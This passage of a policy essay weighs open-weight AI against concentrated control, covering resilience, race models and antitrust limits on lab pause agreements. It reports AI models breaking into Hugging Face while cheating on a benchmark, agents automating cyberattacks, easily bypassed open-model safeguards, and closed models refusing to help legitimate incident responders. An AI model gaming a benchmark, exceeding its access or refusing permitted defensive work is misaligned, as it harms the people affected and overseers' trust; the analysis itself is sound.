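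The five companies' share of compute has risen since 2024, which supports the view that delay helps them entrench themselves. All five are American, so a single US law could cover most of the world's AI compute. But companies would lobby against it and challenge it in court, and a later Congress could repeal it. The law also wouldn't restrain the US government, which supporters of open weights may fear as much as they fear the cloud companies.

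Supervised access lets approved outsiders study a closed model without taking a copy. It could cover models whose weights will never be released, including those a lab keeps for itself or builds for an army. Inspectors could look for secret loyalties in the same version that people will use. But a lab can end a voluntary arrangement, and a government can interrupt access even when the lab is willing to provide it, as the June directive on Fable and Mythos showed.

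Open weights are a dependable remedy in the sense that nobody can take away weights that people have already downloaded, including those of public models. They are much less dependable as a remedy that will still work in five years, because old weights lose value as closed models improve, and new ones depend on a few publishers. Antimonopoly rules look more promising for reducing the concentration of compute, because open weights barely affect who owns the chips.

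Supporters can back more than one of these remedies. A non-discrimination rule could stop cloud companies from refusing to host open-weight models, and a public consortium could keep publishing if Moonshot and Meta stopped. But each alternative to open weights needs a government or a lab to cooperate. People who trust neither have good reason to want their own copy of the weights, though they will need chips to run the model, and governments can restrict chip sales.

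## Whether widely held AI is safer than AI held by a few

The fourth premise of the anti-concentration argument is that power over AI is safer, or more just, when many people hold it. Anyone who objects to domination already has a reason to accept the claim about justice. Publishing weights probably reduces the danger that a few people will use advanced AI to rule everyone else, but increases the danger that somebody will use it to cause a catastrophe, because anyone can download it. The claim about safety therefore holds only if the reduction outweighs the increase.

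### How spreading power could protect people

Rivals can restrain each other. A government that wants to use AI against its neighbours has to consider how they would respond, and they can respond better if they have AI of similar quality. If one country's spies use a model to search for weaknesses in another's power grid, the grid's engineers can use a similar model to look for the same weaknesses and fix them first.

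Relying on many holders of AI to keep each other in check doesn't work for every threat. Fifty laboratories that could each make a dangerous virus wouldn't protect each other, because being able to make a virus doesn't help anyone stop an outbreak. Deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked, and an army is easier to identify than an anonymous criminal.

Defenders may also need a model they control. When Nvidia launched its alliance for open models in July 2026, it argued that defenders who can't run advanced AI on their own infrastructure are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most", Axios reported. A hospital under attack may not want to send its internal records to an outside company, and it can't reach a closed model if the attack has cut its internet connection.

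Supporters add that many people will look for flaws in a published model, as they do with open-source software. But most of the safety benefits of open-source software don't carry over to weights, as thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2*, and at least two differences support this view. Programmers can read source code and see what each line does, but nobody can yet read billions of weights that way. Also, when a program has a bug, its maintainers can publish a fix that most users will want. People who plan to misuse a model will keep the flawed version, so outside testing mostly improves the next model.

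Relying on a few closed systems also creates single points of failure. If most banks and hospitals rely on three models, one outage, theft or government order can affect a large share of them at once, as the June directive on Fable did. Customers of an open-weight model can switch hosts, although they would all share any flaw in the model itself.

### Resilience or non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare two ways of reducing harm from AI. Non-proliferation means trying to keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them, for example by licensing developers or restricting open weights. Resilience means trying to make society better at resisting attacks and recovering from them, on the assumption that some of those people will get the models anyway.

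Narayanan and Kapoor expect non-proliferation to fail. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time and many people know how to do it, so governments would have to control more and more people to get the same result. The controls would also leave the technology with a few companies, so a leak or failure at one could do a lot of damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can reliably tell good uses from bad ones. Someone planning a fraud may ask for an email that looks like an ordinary business email, and a model that refused to write it would have to refuse honest users too. They prefer defences closer to the harm, such as an email filter that can check who sent a message and where its links lead.

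The fraud example is convincing, partly because a fraud that gets past the filter does limited damage. Biology is a harder case because governments need years to stockpile protective equipment and improve ventilation, and a single failure could kill millions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to prepare. But open-weight models now match the cyber skills of closed ones after six or seven months, which is enough time for a bank to update its software but too short for any country to rebuild its public health system.

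Non-proliferation can be useful even if it is temporary. Keeping a model closed for a year makes society more resilient if software companies use that time to fix the flaws the model can find, but it only postpones the problem if they do nothing.

### What developers can't undo

A developer that publishes its weights can no longer control who uses the model or how, and cannot undo the release if it proves to be a mistake. In November 2026 the security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, a tool for testing computer defences, because hackers were using it to automate attacks. Independent copies were still available afterwards, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). CyberStrikeAI is ordinary software, not model weights, but a developer who regretted publishing a model would have the same problem.

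In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers' access to it in a crisis. As thezvi points out, no developer can build a kill switch into an open-weight model. The bill effectively exempts such models, but supporters of open weights fear that a later version might not.

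A developer's decision to publish a model's weights has to be right for as long as anyone keeps the files, even after others have retrained the model and connected it to tools that didn't exist when it came out.

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Replying to the industry letter in a piece Anthropic published, Dario Amodei opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He described two "nightmare scenarios" and said he thought a ban on business use would not prevent either.

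He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind, though not the only one. This fear doesn't depend on whether such a government publishes its weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

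Many supporters of open weights share this fear of concentrated power, but they disagree with Amodei about the remedy. He wants to keep American developers ahead, which would leave the most advanced AI with a few companies under one government.

His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may well be riskier in these cases, because developers can't control them after release.

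Two of his three proposed measures, curbs on chips and on distillation, mainly address the first fear. He says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier despite their shortage of chips.

The third is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wants the tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He mentions promising research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules. Testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thinks that may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

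He agreed with much of the industry letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. As a counterexample, he said that a capable enough model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials. Defending people against it would take years, even if the effort went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines.

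Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, so part of the defence can be faster than Amodei implies. But making enough doses and giving them to billions of people took much longer, and millions died in the meantime. A software company, by contrast, can send a fix to most of its customers' computers within days.

His testing proposal formally treats open and closed models alike, but it would probably be stricter for open ones. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add a filter and try again, much as Anthropic did with Fable in June. The developer of an open-weight model would have to show that the model stays safe even after someone removes its safeguards. That requirement is fair if open weights really do add danger, but otherwise it would place a heavy burden on competitors.

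### The break-in at Hugging Face

Computer security offers more evidence than biology. One of the most informative cases is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's closed models carried out while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, describes many thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The intruder got in through the system that processes datasets, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several groups of internal computers. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

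Staff had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events to find out what the intruder had done. The closed models refused to help because the work meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own hardware and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company's systems during the analysis.

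Willison saw the incident as part of the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure their software. It shows why a company might want to have its own capable model ready before an attack. The best model Hugging Face could find was Chinese, and American officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese models that same month.

Hugging Face said explicitly that it had not concluded that closed labs should drop their safeguards. Closed labs could also help defenders by relaxing the safeguards for people they have vetted. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Such programmes could meet much of the need, but the lab decides who qualifies, and a small clinic probably won't have applied before it needs help.

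The attack is evidence against the idea that AI is safe as long as developers keep the weights private. Only OpenAI held the weights of these models, and it still lost control of them. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the rogue model had been permanently switched off, according to a reporter's notes that thezvi quotes. If OpenAI had already published the weights, it could have switched off only its own copy.

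### Attackers and defenders in autumn 2026

By November there was also evidence about criminals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used agentic offensive frameworks. These programs direct an AI model through the stages of a break-in, and security professionals originally used them to test clients' defences. The NCSC said attackers could now work quickly, persistently and cheaply by combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on someone else's servers.

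The rise was expected, since the NCSC had forecast in 2025 that most groups of attackers would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

Opponents of open weights can point out that attackers need little expertise. The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave decisions to AI agents. One of its analysts, Eric Loui, said the safeguards on older open models were easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

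Other governments have reached similar conclusions. Italy's cybersecurity agency found that AI hacking frameworks gave less experienced attackers power and reach that traditional hacking rarely had, according to Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026). The frameworks are free, and criminals on Russian-language forums have been asking for tutors and for models without safeguards. American officials have dealt with incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

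But the British findings also support Narayanan and Kapoor. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new, and the agents' tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get, as Martin (2026) noted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attacks are also easy to detect for now, because the agents try so many things. The NCSC thought that good security practice, which the victims hadn't applied, could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This suggests that resilience could achieve a lot, but that organisations may be slow to act.

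Nobody has shown how many of these attacks depended on open weights. The NCSC mentioned open models and illegal resellers together without saying which mattered more. Attackers also misuse closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude. If open models disappeared, some attackers would presumably switch to resellers and stolen accounts, where they would pay more and closed labs could cut off the ones they caught. But withholding future open-weight models wouldn't force the criminals Loui described to switch, because they already have older ones that work well enough.

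David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI favours attackers for now, mostly for reasons unrelated to who holds the weights. An attack either works or fails, so an AI agent can tell when to try something else, but defence rarely gives such a clear signal. Defenders also work on live systems, where a faulty patch can shut down a business as thoroughly as an attack would, so a person has to weigh each step. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's conclusion that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can, and giving defenders more models won't solve that problem.

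Defenders have an advantage when they can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever".

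The capability lag between closed and open models is useful for safety. If software companies can use the best closed models first, they have about half a year to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something comparable. Supporters of open weights generally want the lag to shrink because it leaves power with the closed labs, but a shorter lag would also give defenders less time.

### Why more competitors might take less care

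Developers can also cause a disaster by accident, and they may become more careless if others are close behind them. Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness would probably do good in the short term and could make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. But it could also make the race to build advanced AI much closer. A developer that is two years ahead can spend a year making its system safe. If its methods are public, its competitors will catch up, and it can't pause without losing the lead. Bostrom was more positive about openness about safety techniques, which can help every developer avoid accidents.

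*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters.

- Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*. If *µ* is large, differences in ability mostly decide the race, and skimping on safety gains a team little.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
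- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

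Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

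*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. With *e* and *µ* both set to 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

The risk also rises when teams know more about their own or each other's ability. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes more risks. If every team knows everyone's ability, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when *e* is 1.

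| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own ability and ability matters far more than caution. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With *µ* at 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

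Publishing weights could add to the danger because it helps more developers get near the frontier and lets them measure exactly what a rival's model can do. It can also shrink the leader's advantage. If every team knows everyone's ability and *e* is 1, cutting that advantage from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%.

But publishing might also reduce enmity. A company that loses to a developer of open-weight models gets a copy of the winning model, whereas losing to a closed lab could put it out of business. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies among the ways to reduce enmity. When no team knows any team's abilities, including its own, enmity and the number of teams affect the risk only through their product, so if publishing doubled the number of teams and halved the enmity, the risk wouldn't change.

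The race model is a poor guide to the size of the risk. It assumes a single finish line, while real developers release new models every few months and can learn from smaller accidents. It also leaves out regulators and customers who avoid careless companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing each other if nobody published weights. The model is probably most useful for showing that a developer with a comfortable lead has room to be careful, although nothing guarantees that it will be.

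### Five holders or fifty

Some invented numbers can illustrate what the premise requires. Suppose five organisations hold the most capable AI, and each year there is a 5% chance that one of them uses it to impose a tyranny, perhaps through an AI-enabled coup. Suppose also that if 50 organisations held it, the others could resist better and the chance would fall to 2%.

Spreading the AI to 45 more holders has then removed three percentage points of risk. Let *q* be the chance that an added holder causes a catastrophe in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. As long as *q* is small, the 45 together add a risk of about 45*q*. If a catastrophe would be as bad as a tyranny, spreading the AI reduces the expected harm only when

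45*q* < 0.03, or *q* < 0.00067

Each added holder must therefore bring less than about a 0.07% chance of catastrophe a year, or 1 in 1,500.

A well-run university might be that safe. But anyone can download published weights, careful or not, so there could be far more than 50 holders. If 10,000 people had the skill and equipment to do serious harm with a published model, and the chance of tyranny still fell by only three percentage points, each person could add a risk of at most about 1 in 330,000 before the total added risk exceeded that reduction.

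The limit also changes if the two harms aren't equally bad. If the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the tyranny, the limit for the original 45 falls to about 0.007%. If the tyranny would be ten times as bad, perhaps because it would last for centuries, the limit rises to about 0.7%.

The first few additional holders probably do the most to prevent tyranny. In this example, going from 5 holders to 50 cuts the chance of tyranny by 60%. If every tenfold increase had the same effect, the acceptable risk from each new holder would fall quickly as their number grew.

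| Number of holders | Yearly chance of tyranny | Highest acceptable yearly risk from each added holder |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 10 | From 5% to 3.8% | 0.24% |
| From 10 to 20 | From 3.8% to 2.9% | 0.09% |
| From 20 to 50 | From 2.9% to 2% | 0.03% |
| From 50 to 500 | From 2% to 0.8% | 0.003% |

Someone could think five holders of a model's weights are far too few without wanting everyone to have them. Sharing the weights with a few dozen vetted organisations in different countries would give much of the protection against tyranny that open release offers, with less risk of misuse. But somebody would have to choose those organisations, and that person or government would gain some of the power the policy was meant to spread.

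The calculation ignores who the holders are. Five companies in five countries would check each other better than five under the same government. It also ignores hardware, and accounting for hardware probably weakens the case for open weights. Resisting an army of AI agents may take many chips, while a criminal might need only one running copy of a model. An additional holder with few chips could therefore add the full risk of misuse but do little to prevent tyranny.

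Other omitted factors favour open weights. Some new holders will prevent catastrophes, such as a company that uses its own model to investigate a break-in. If comparable weights are already online, another release adds little danger. The risk of tyranny also builds up over time. At 5% a year, the chance of at least one tyranny within 30 years is about 79%, compared with 45% at 2%. A society that starts with five holders can move to 50 later, a change that is hard to reverse, but only if none of the five has taken over by then.

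Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, which will differ between models. The premise looks plausible for a model whose worst likely misuse is breaking into badly maintained computers, because the harm from each added holder is limited and organisations can prevent most of it. It looks much weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because one holder among thousands would be enough to cause one.

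## When a safety agreement between competitors is a cartel

Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, so some developers would rather stop before they build one. But a company that stops alone mostly gives the lead to a competitor. Anthropic made this point in June 2026 and said it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). That would be a safety agreement, in which several AI developers commit to test, delay, limit or oversee their models on shared terms. Many people who fear concentrated power would call it a cartel, because competitors would be promising each other to hold back their products.

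Economists use "cartel" for competitors who agree to limit output, prices or entry instead of competing. The definition does not depend on motive. Members may sincerely believe that their agreement protects the public while also profiting from it. It is therefore more useful to know what an agreement between the closed labs would do, and whom it would affect, than whether the labs are sincere.

### What US law forbids

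Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so judges have developed two ways of deciding which ones are illegal. They judge most agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", comparing the good an agreement does for competition with the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal in themselves (per se), whatever the companies' reasons.

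In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, worked out how these rules might apply to AI developers. Felstead wants the labs to cooperate more on safety but thinks the law is a serious obstacle. If two labs promised not to undercut each other's prices so that both could afford safety research, a court could call that price fixing and refuse to consider the justification, however good the research was.

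A joint pause looks like an output restriction, because developers would agree to stop building and releasing models for a time. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court wrote that agreements among competitors to limit output are ordinarily illegal in themselves because they are so likely to harm competition.

A pause wouldn't necessarily reduce the amount of AI that anyone buys. Existing models would stay on sale, and customers would lose only the better model they would have had a few months later. That probably doesn't make a pause legal, since Felstead counts limits on development as output restrictions too. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of colluding to delay pollution controls by agreeing not to compete in developing them, and the companies settled without admitting it.

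The labs can draw one argument from the football case. The Court weighed the college association's rules instead of condemning them outright, because sports teams have to agree on some rules before they can play at all. It still found that the association's rules broke the law. Judges may also hesitate to condemn a type of agreement they have little experience of, which would help AI developers. But the comparison with sport is weak, because Anthropic and OpenAI can sell models without agreeing on anything.

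Even a court willing to weigh a pause might refuse to count safety in its favour. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers couldn't defend their ban by arguing that competition was bad for their industry. The case for a joint pause has the same weakness, since its supporters say that competition between AI developers is the danger.

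Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers than with engineers. An engineer's client uses the building and so bears some of the risk of a bad design, but the worst AI accidents would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer. Customers therefore can't make the industry careful by choosing a careful supplier.

A lab's lawyers also have to consider how much a lawsuit could cost. Private plaintiffs can win three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials have promised not to. Felstead argues that these risks deter companies from making safety agreements that might well survive in court.

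### The terms that make a pause work

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme for a joint pause. Testers would check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and any similar models, and wouldn't publish related research. The other developers would learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too. The developers would resume only after they had investigated the danger and the models met set safety thresholds.

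Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What the developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to pay for outside tests, report failures to each other and pause | High, because a court could find it illegal in itself |
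| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Lower, but still real |
| Pausing requirement | Obeying a law | None |

Unfortunately, a pause that needs no agreement between labs is also the kind least likely to work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extinction risks, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

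To be confident that its competitors would keep to a pause, a lab would want them to commit to it, report failures, let someone check on them and accept penalties for cheating. A contract with those terms would make the pause easier to enforce, but also easier to challenge under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it would prove that the competitors had made an agreement, which is usually the hardest thing for a plaintiff to prove.

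The mutual auditor is meant to get around this. Each lab signs a contract only with the auditor, so no lab promises anything directly to a competitor. But a failed test at OpenAI could still stop work at Anthropic. Felstead thinks the labs would have a respectable argument for case-by-case treatment if the auditor were really independent and had to apply objective tests without discretion. That design would also reassure people outside the agreement, because no lab could trigger a pause to suit its own release schedule.

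OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its charter, long before the current dispute. It promised that if a careful competitor came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A company may decide by itself to stop competing, but it needs the competitor's consent to assist it, and Felstead thinks the resulting deal could break Section 1. The charter is so vague about what would trigger the promise that OpenAI may never have to keep it.

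### Why a cartel needs to restrain outsiders

A simple example shows where a cartel's profits come from and how open weights threaten them. Suppose that at a price of *P*, customers buy 100 − *P* units of AI, and that each unit costs the closed labs 10 to supply. Their total profit is then

(*P* − 10) × (100 − *P*)

If the labs act as one company, their most profitable price is 55. They sell 45 units, make 45 on each and earn a total profit of 2,025. If they compete hard on price, the price falls to 10, and they sell 90 units and make no profit. The cartel halves the amount of AI people use, which is why lawyers treat fixing prices and restricting output as much the same offence.

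Now suppose that hosting firms offer an equally good open-weight model at 20. These firms are the competitive fringe, suppliers outside a cartel whose offers limit what the cartel can charge. The closed labs lose their customers if they charge more than 20, so they can earn at most 10 on each of 80 units, or 800.

The published model is usually a little worse. If customers would pay 15 more per unit for the closed model, the labs can charge up to 35.

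| Situation | Price | Units sold | Closed labs' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs compete on price | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Cartel, with an equal open-weight model at 20 | 20 | 80 | 800 |
| Cartel, with a slightly worse open-weight model at 20 | 35 | 65 | 1,625 |
| Cartel, with no open-weight model | 55 | 45 | 2,025 |

A cartel can still make money while the fringe exists, but only because the hosts' price in this example is above the labs' costs. If hosts could charge 10, the cartel would earn nothing. The labs gain 1,225 from getting rid of an equal open-weight model, more than the 800 they gain from forming a cartel. A cartel that wants large profits therefore has to restrain the fringe, for example by persuading a government to require licenses for models or limit who can host them.

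An effective safety agreement also has to restrain developers outside it. Suppose the closed labs pause for a year, and open-weight developers are four months behind but keep up their pace. After four months, the open-weight developers would reach the point where the labs stopped. They would spend the other eight going further, and anyone could download the results. In practice they would probably slow down somewhat, because they learn from the closed labs' methods and outputs, but the pause would still delay a dangerous ability much less than the labs intended. The labs would need the open-weight developers to join the pause, or governments to stop those developers.

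The members of a cartel and the members of a sincere safety agreement therefore make the same request of a person who publishes weights. Both groups also need a way to catch members who cheat. In the example, two labs that share the full cartel profit equally earn about 1,012 each, but if one of them secretly cuts its price to 54, it takes the whole market and earns 2,024. Similarly, a lab that secretly continues training during a pause could gain a large advantage.

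If the closed labs in the example pause without the fringe and a published model catches up during the pause, the most they can charge falls from 35 to 20, and their profit falls from 1,625 to 800. A lab that pauses on those terms is giving up a lot of money, which is good evidence that it is worried about safety. But it also has an equally strong financial reason to ask the government to slow down everyone else.

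Slowing down can also increase developers' profits without any rise in prices. Developers spend part of their budgets just to keep up with each other. If two labs would each spend 300 on a new model and end up with the same customers as before, each saves 300 if neither builds it, but their customers don't get a better model.

Outsiders may be able to tell a safety agreement from a cartel by which models it restrains. A safety agreement needs to restrain only dangerous models, whereas a cartel wants to restrain every good substitute, including harmless ones, because even a cheap model that only summarises contracts takes business from its members. The exemption for less capable models in Amodei's July testing proposal is therefore some evidence that he wasn't trying to protect prices. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the published model that competes best with Fable is also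 likely to be among the most useful to a hacker.

### The call to slow down and the request for a waiver

These questions stopped being hypothetical on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that frontier developers had to improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". The plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

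The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

David Sacks replied on X within a day or so. He had been the White House's AI czar until March and still chaired the president's council of science advisers. He told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). If they were worried about superintelligence, he wrote, the easiest way not to build it was "for you to agree not to build it". He wanted them to rely on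 product liability, which lets people sue over harm a product has caused, instead of asking for an official approval process.

Sacks's charge is a fair warning about the waiver, but his alternative has a gap. Without a waiver, the leading labs could be taken to court for agreeing not to build something. Each could legally stop on its own, but its competitors might carry on. Liability may work well for ordinary defects, but it is less useful against a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

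### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want to represent other subscribers too, and are asking for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

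The plaintiffs' complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan reports that all its evidence comes from executives' public statements and the press. In the complaint's account, Amodei's essay was the offer. Two days after it appeared, Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

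The subscribers treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. If courts accept that reasoning, companies will stop asking in public whether their safety talks are legal. That would hurt anyone who suspects a cartel, because outsiders would know less.

The subscribers don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. After *Professional Engineers*, they may not need to, because a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is no defence. But they do have to show that the companies made an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to find a violation where competitors merely watch each other and act alike.

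Altman's first response is weaker evidence of an agreement than it looks. In the text reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", but his only specific promise was to give independent evaluators employee-like access, which doesn't limit output. Lehane's statement is worse for the companies because it shows contact between competitors, though it doesn't show what they agreed. The subscribers would also have to prove that models improved more slowly than they otherwise would have, and how much that reduced the value of a subscription.

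No court appears to have ruled on any of this by early December.

### How much exemption the companies want

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations. In October, however, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging," meaning that the companies were trying to keep competitors out.

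The requested waiver for conversations would let one lab warn another that a training method had produced a model that deceives its testers. Labs could go further with an exemption for a slowdown and agree on when to release their products.

US law treats agreements to share information more leniently than agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes a 2015 statute that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. Another statute guarantees that courts will weigh joint research ventures case by case and can limit damages to the actual loss, but expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could extend the second statute to pauses with a specific safety trigger, as long as the process was transparent, temporary and open to review.

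Regulators could also help without new legislation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain which safety agreements they would weigh case by case. The guidelines wouldn't bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers, so they would reduce the labs' legal risk but not remove it.

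Critics of monopoly power were as suspicious as Sacks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also proposed a way to structure safety talks between the companies until Washington provides real leadership. Even Felstead, who wants the labs to cooperate more, opposes giving them a general exemption from antitrust law. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to make developers stop when a model crosses set capability thresholds, though that is also the least likely to happen soon.

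Amodei moved in the same direction in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected a general pause and outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. It would also limit the pace of frontier development and how fast AI can be used to improve itself. In the terms of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, this replaces an agreement with a legal requirement, and companies that slow down because a statute requires it aren't conspiring.

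### Telling the two apart

A cartel and a safety agreement can impose the same restrictions for different reasons, so outsiders have to judge an agreement by its terms. These questions can help, though a careful cartel could answer some of them well.

| Question | More like a cartel | More like a safety agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | Customers and outsiders | The members |
| Does it cover prices or customers? | Yes | No, only dangerous work |
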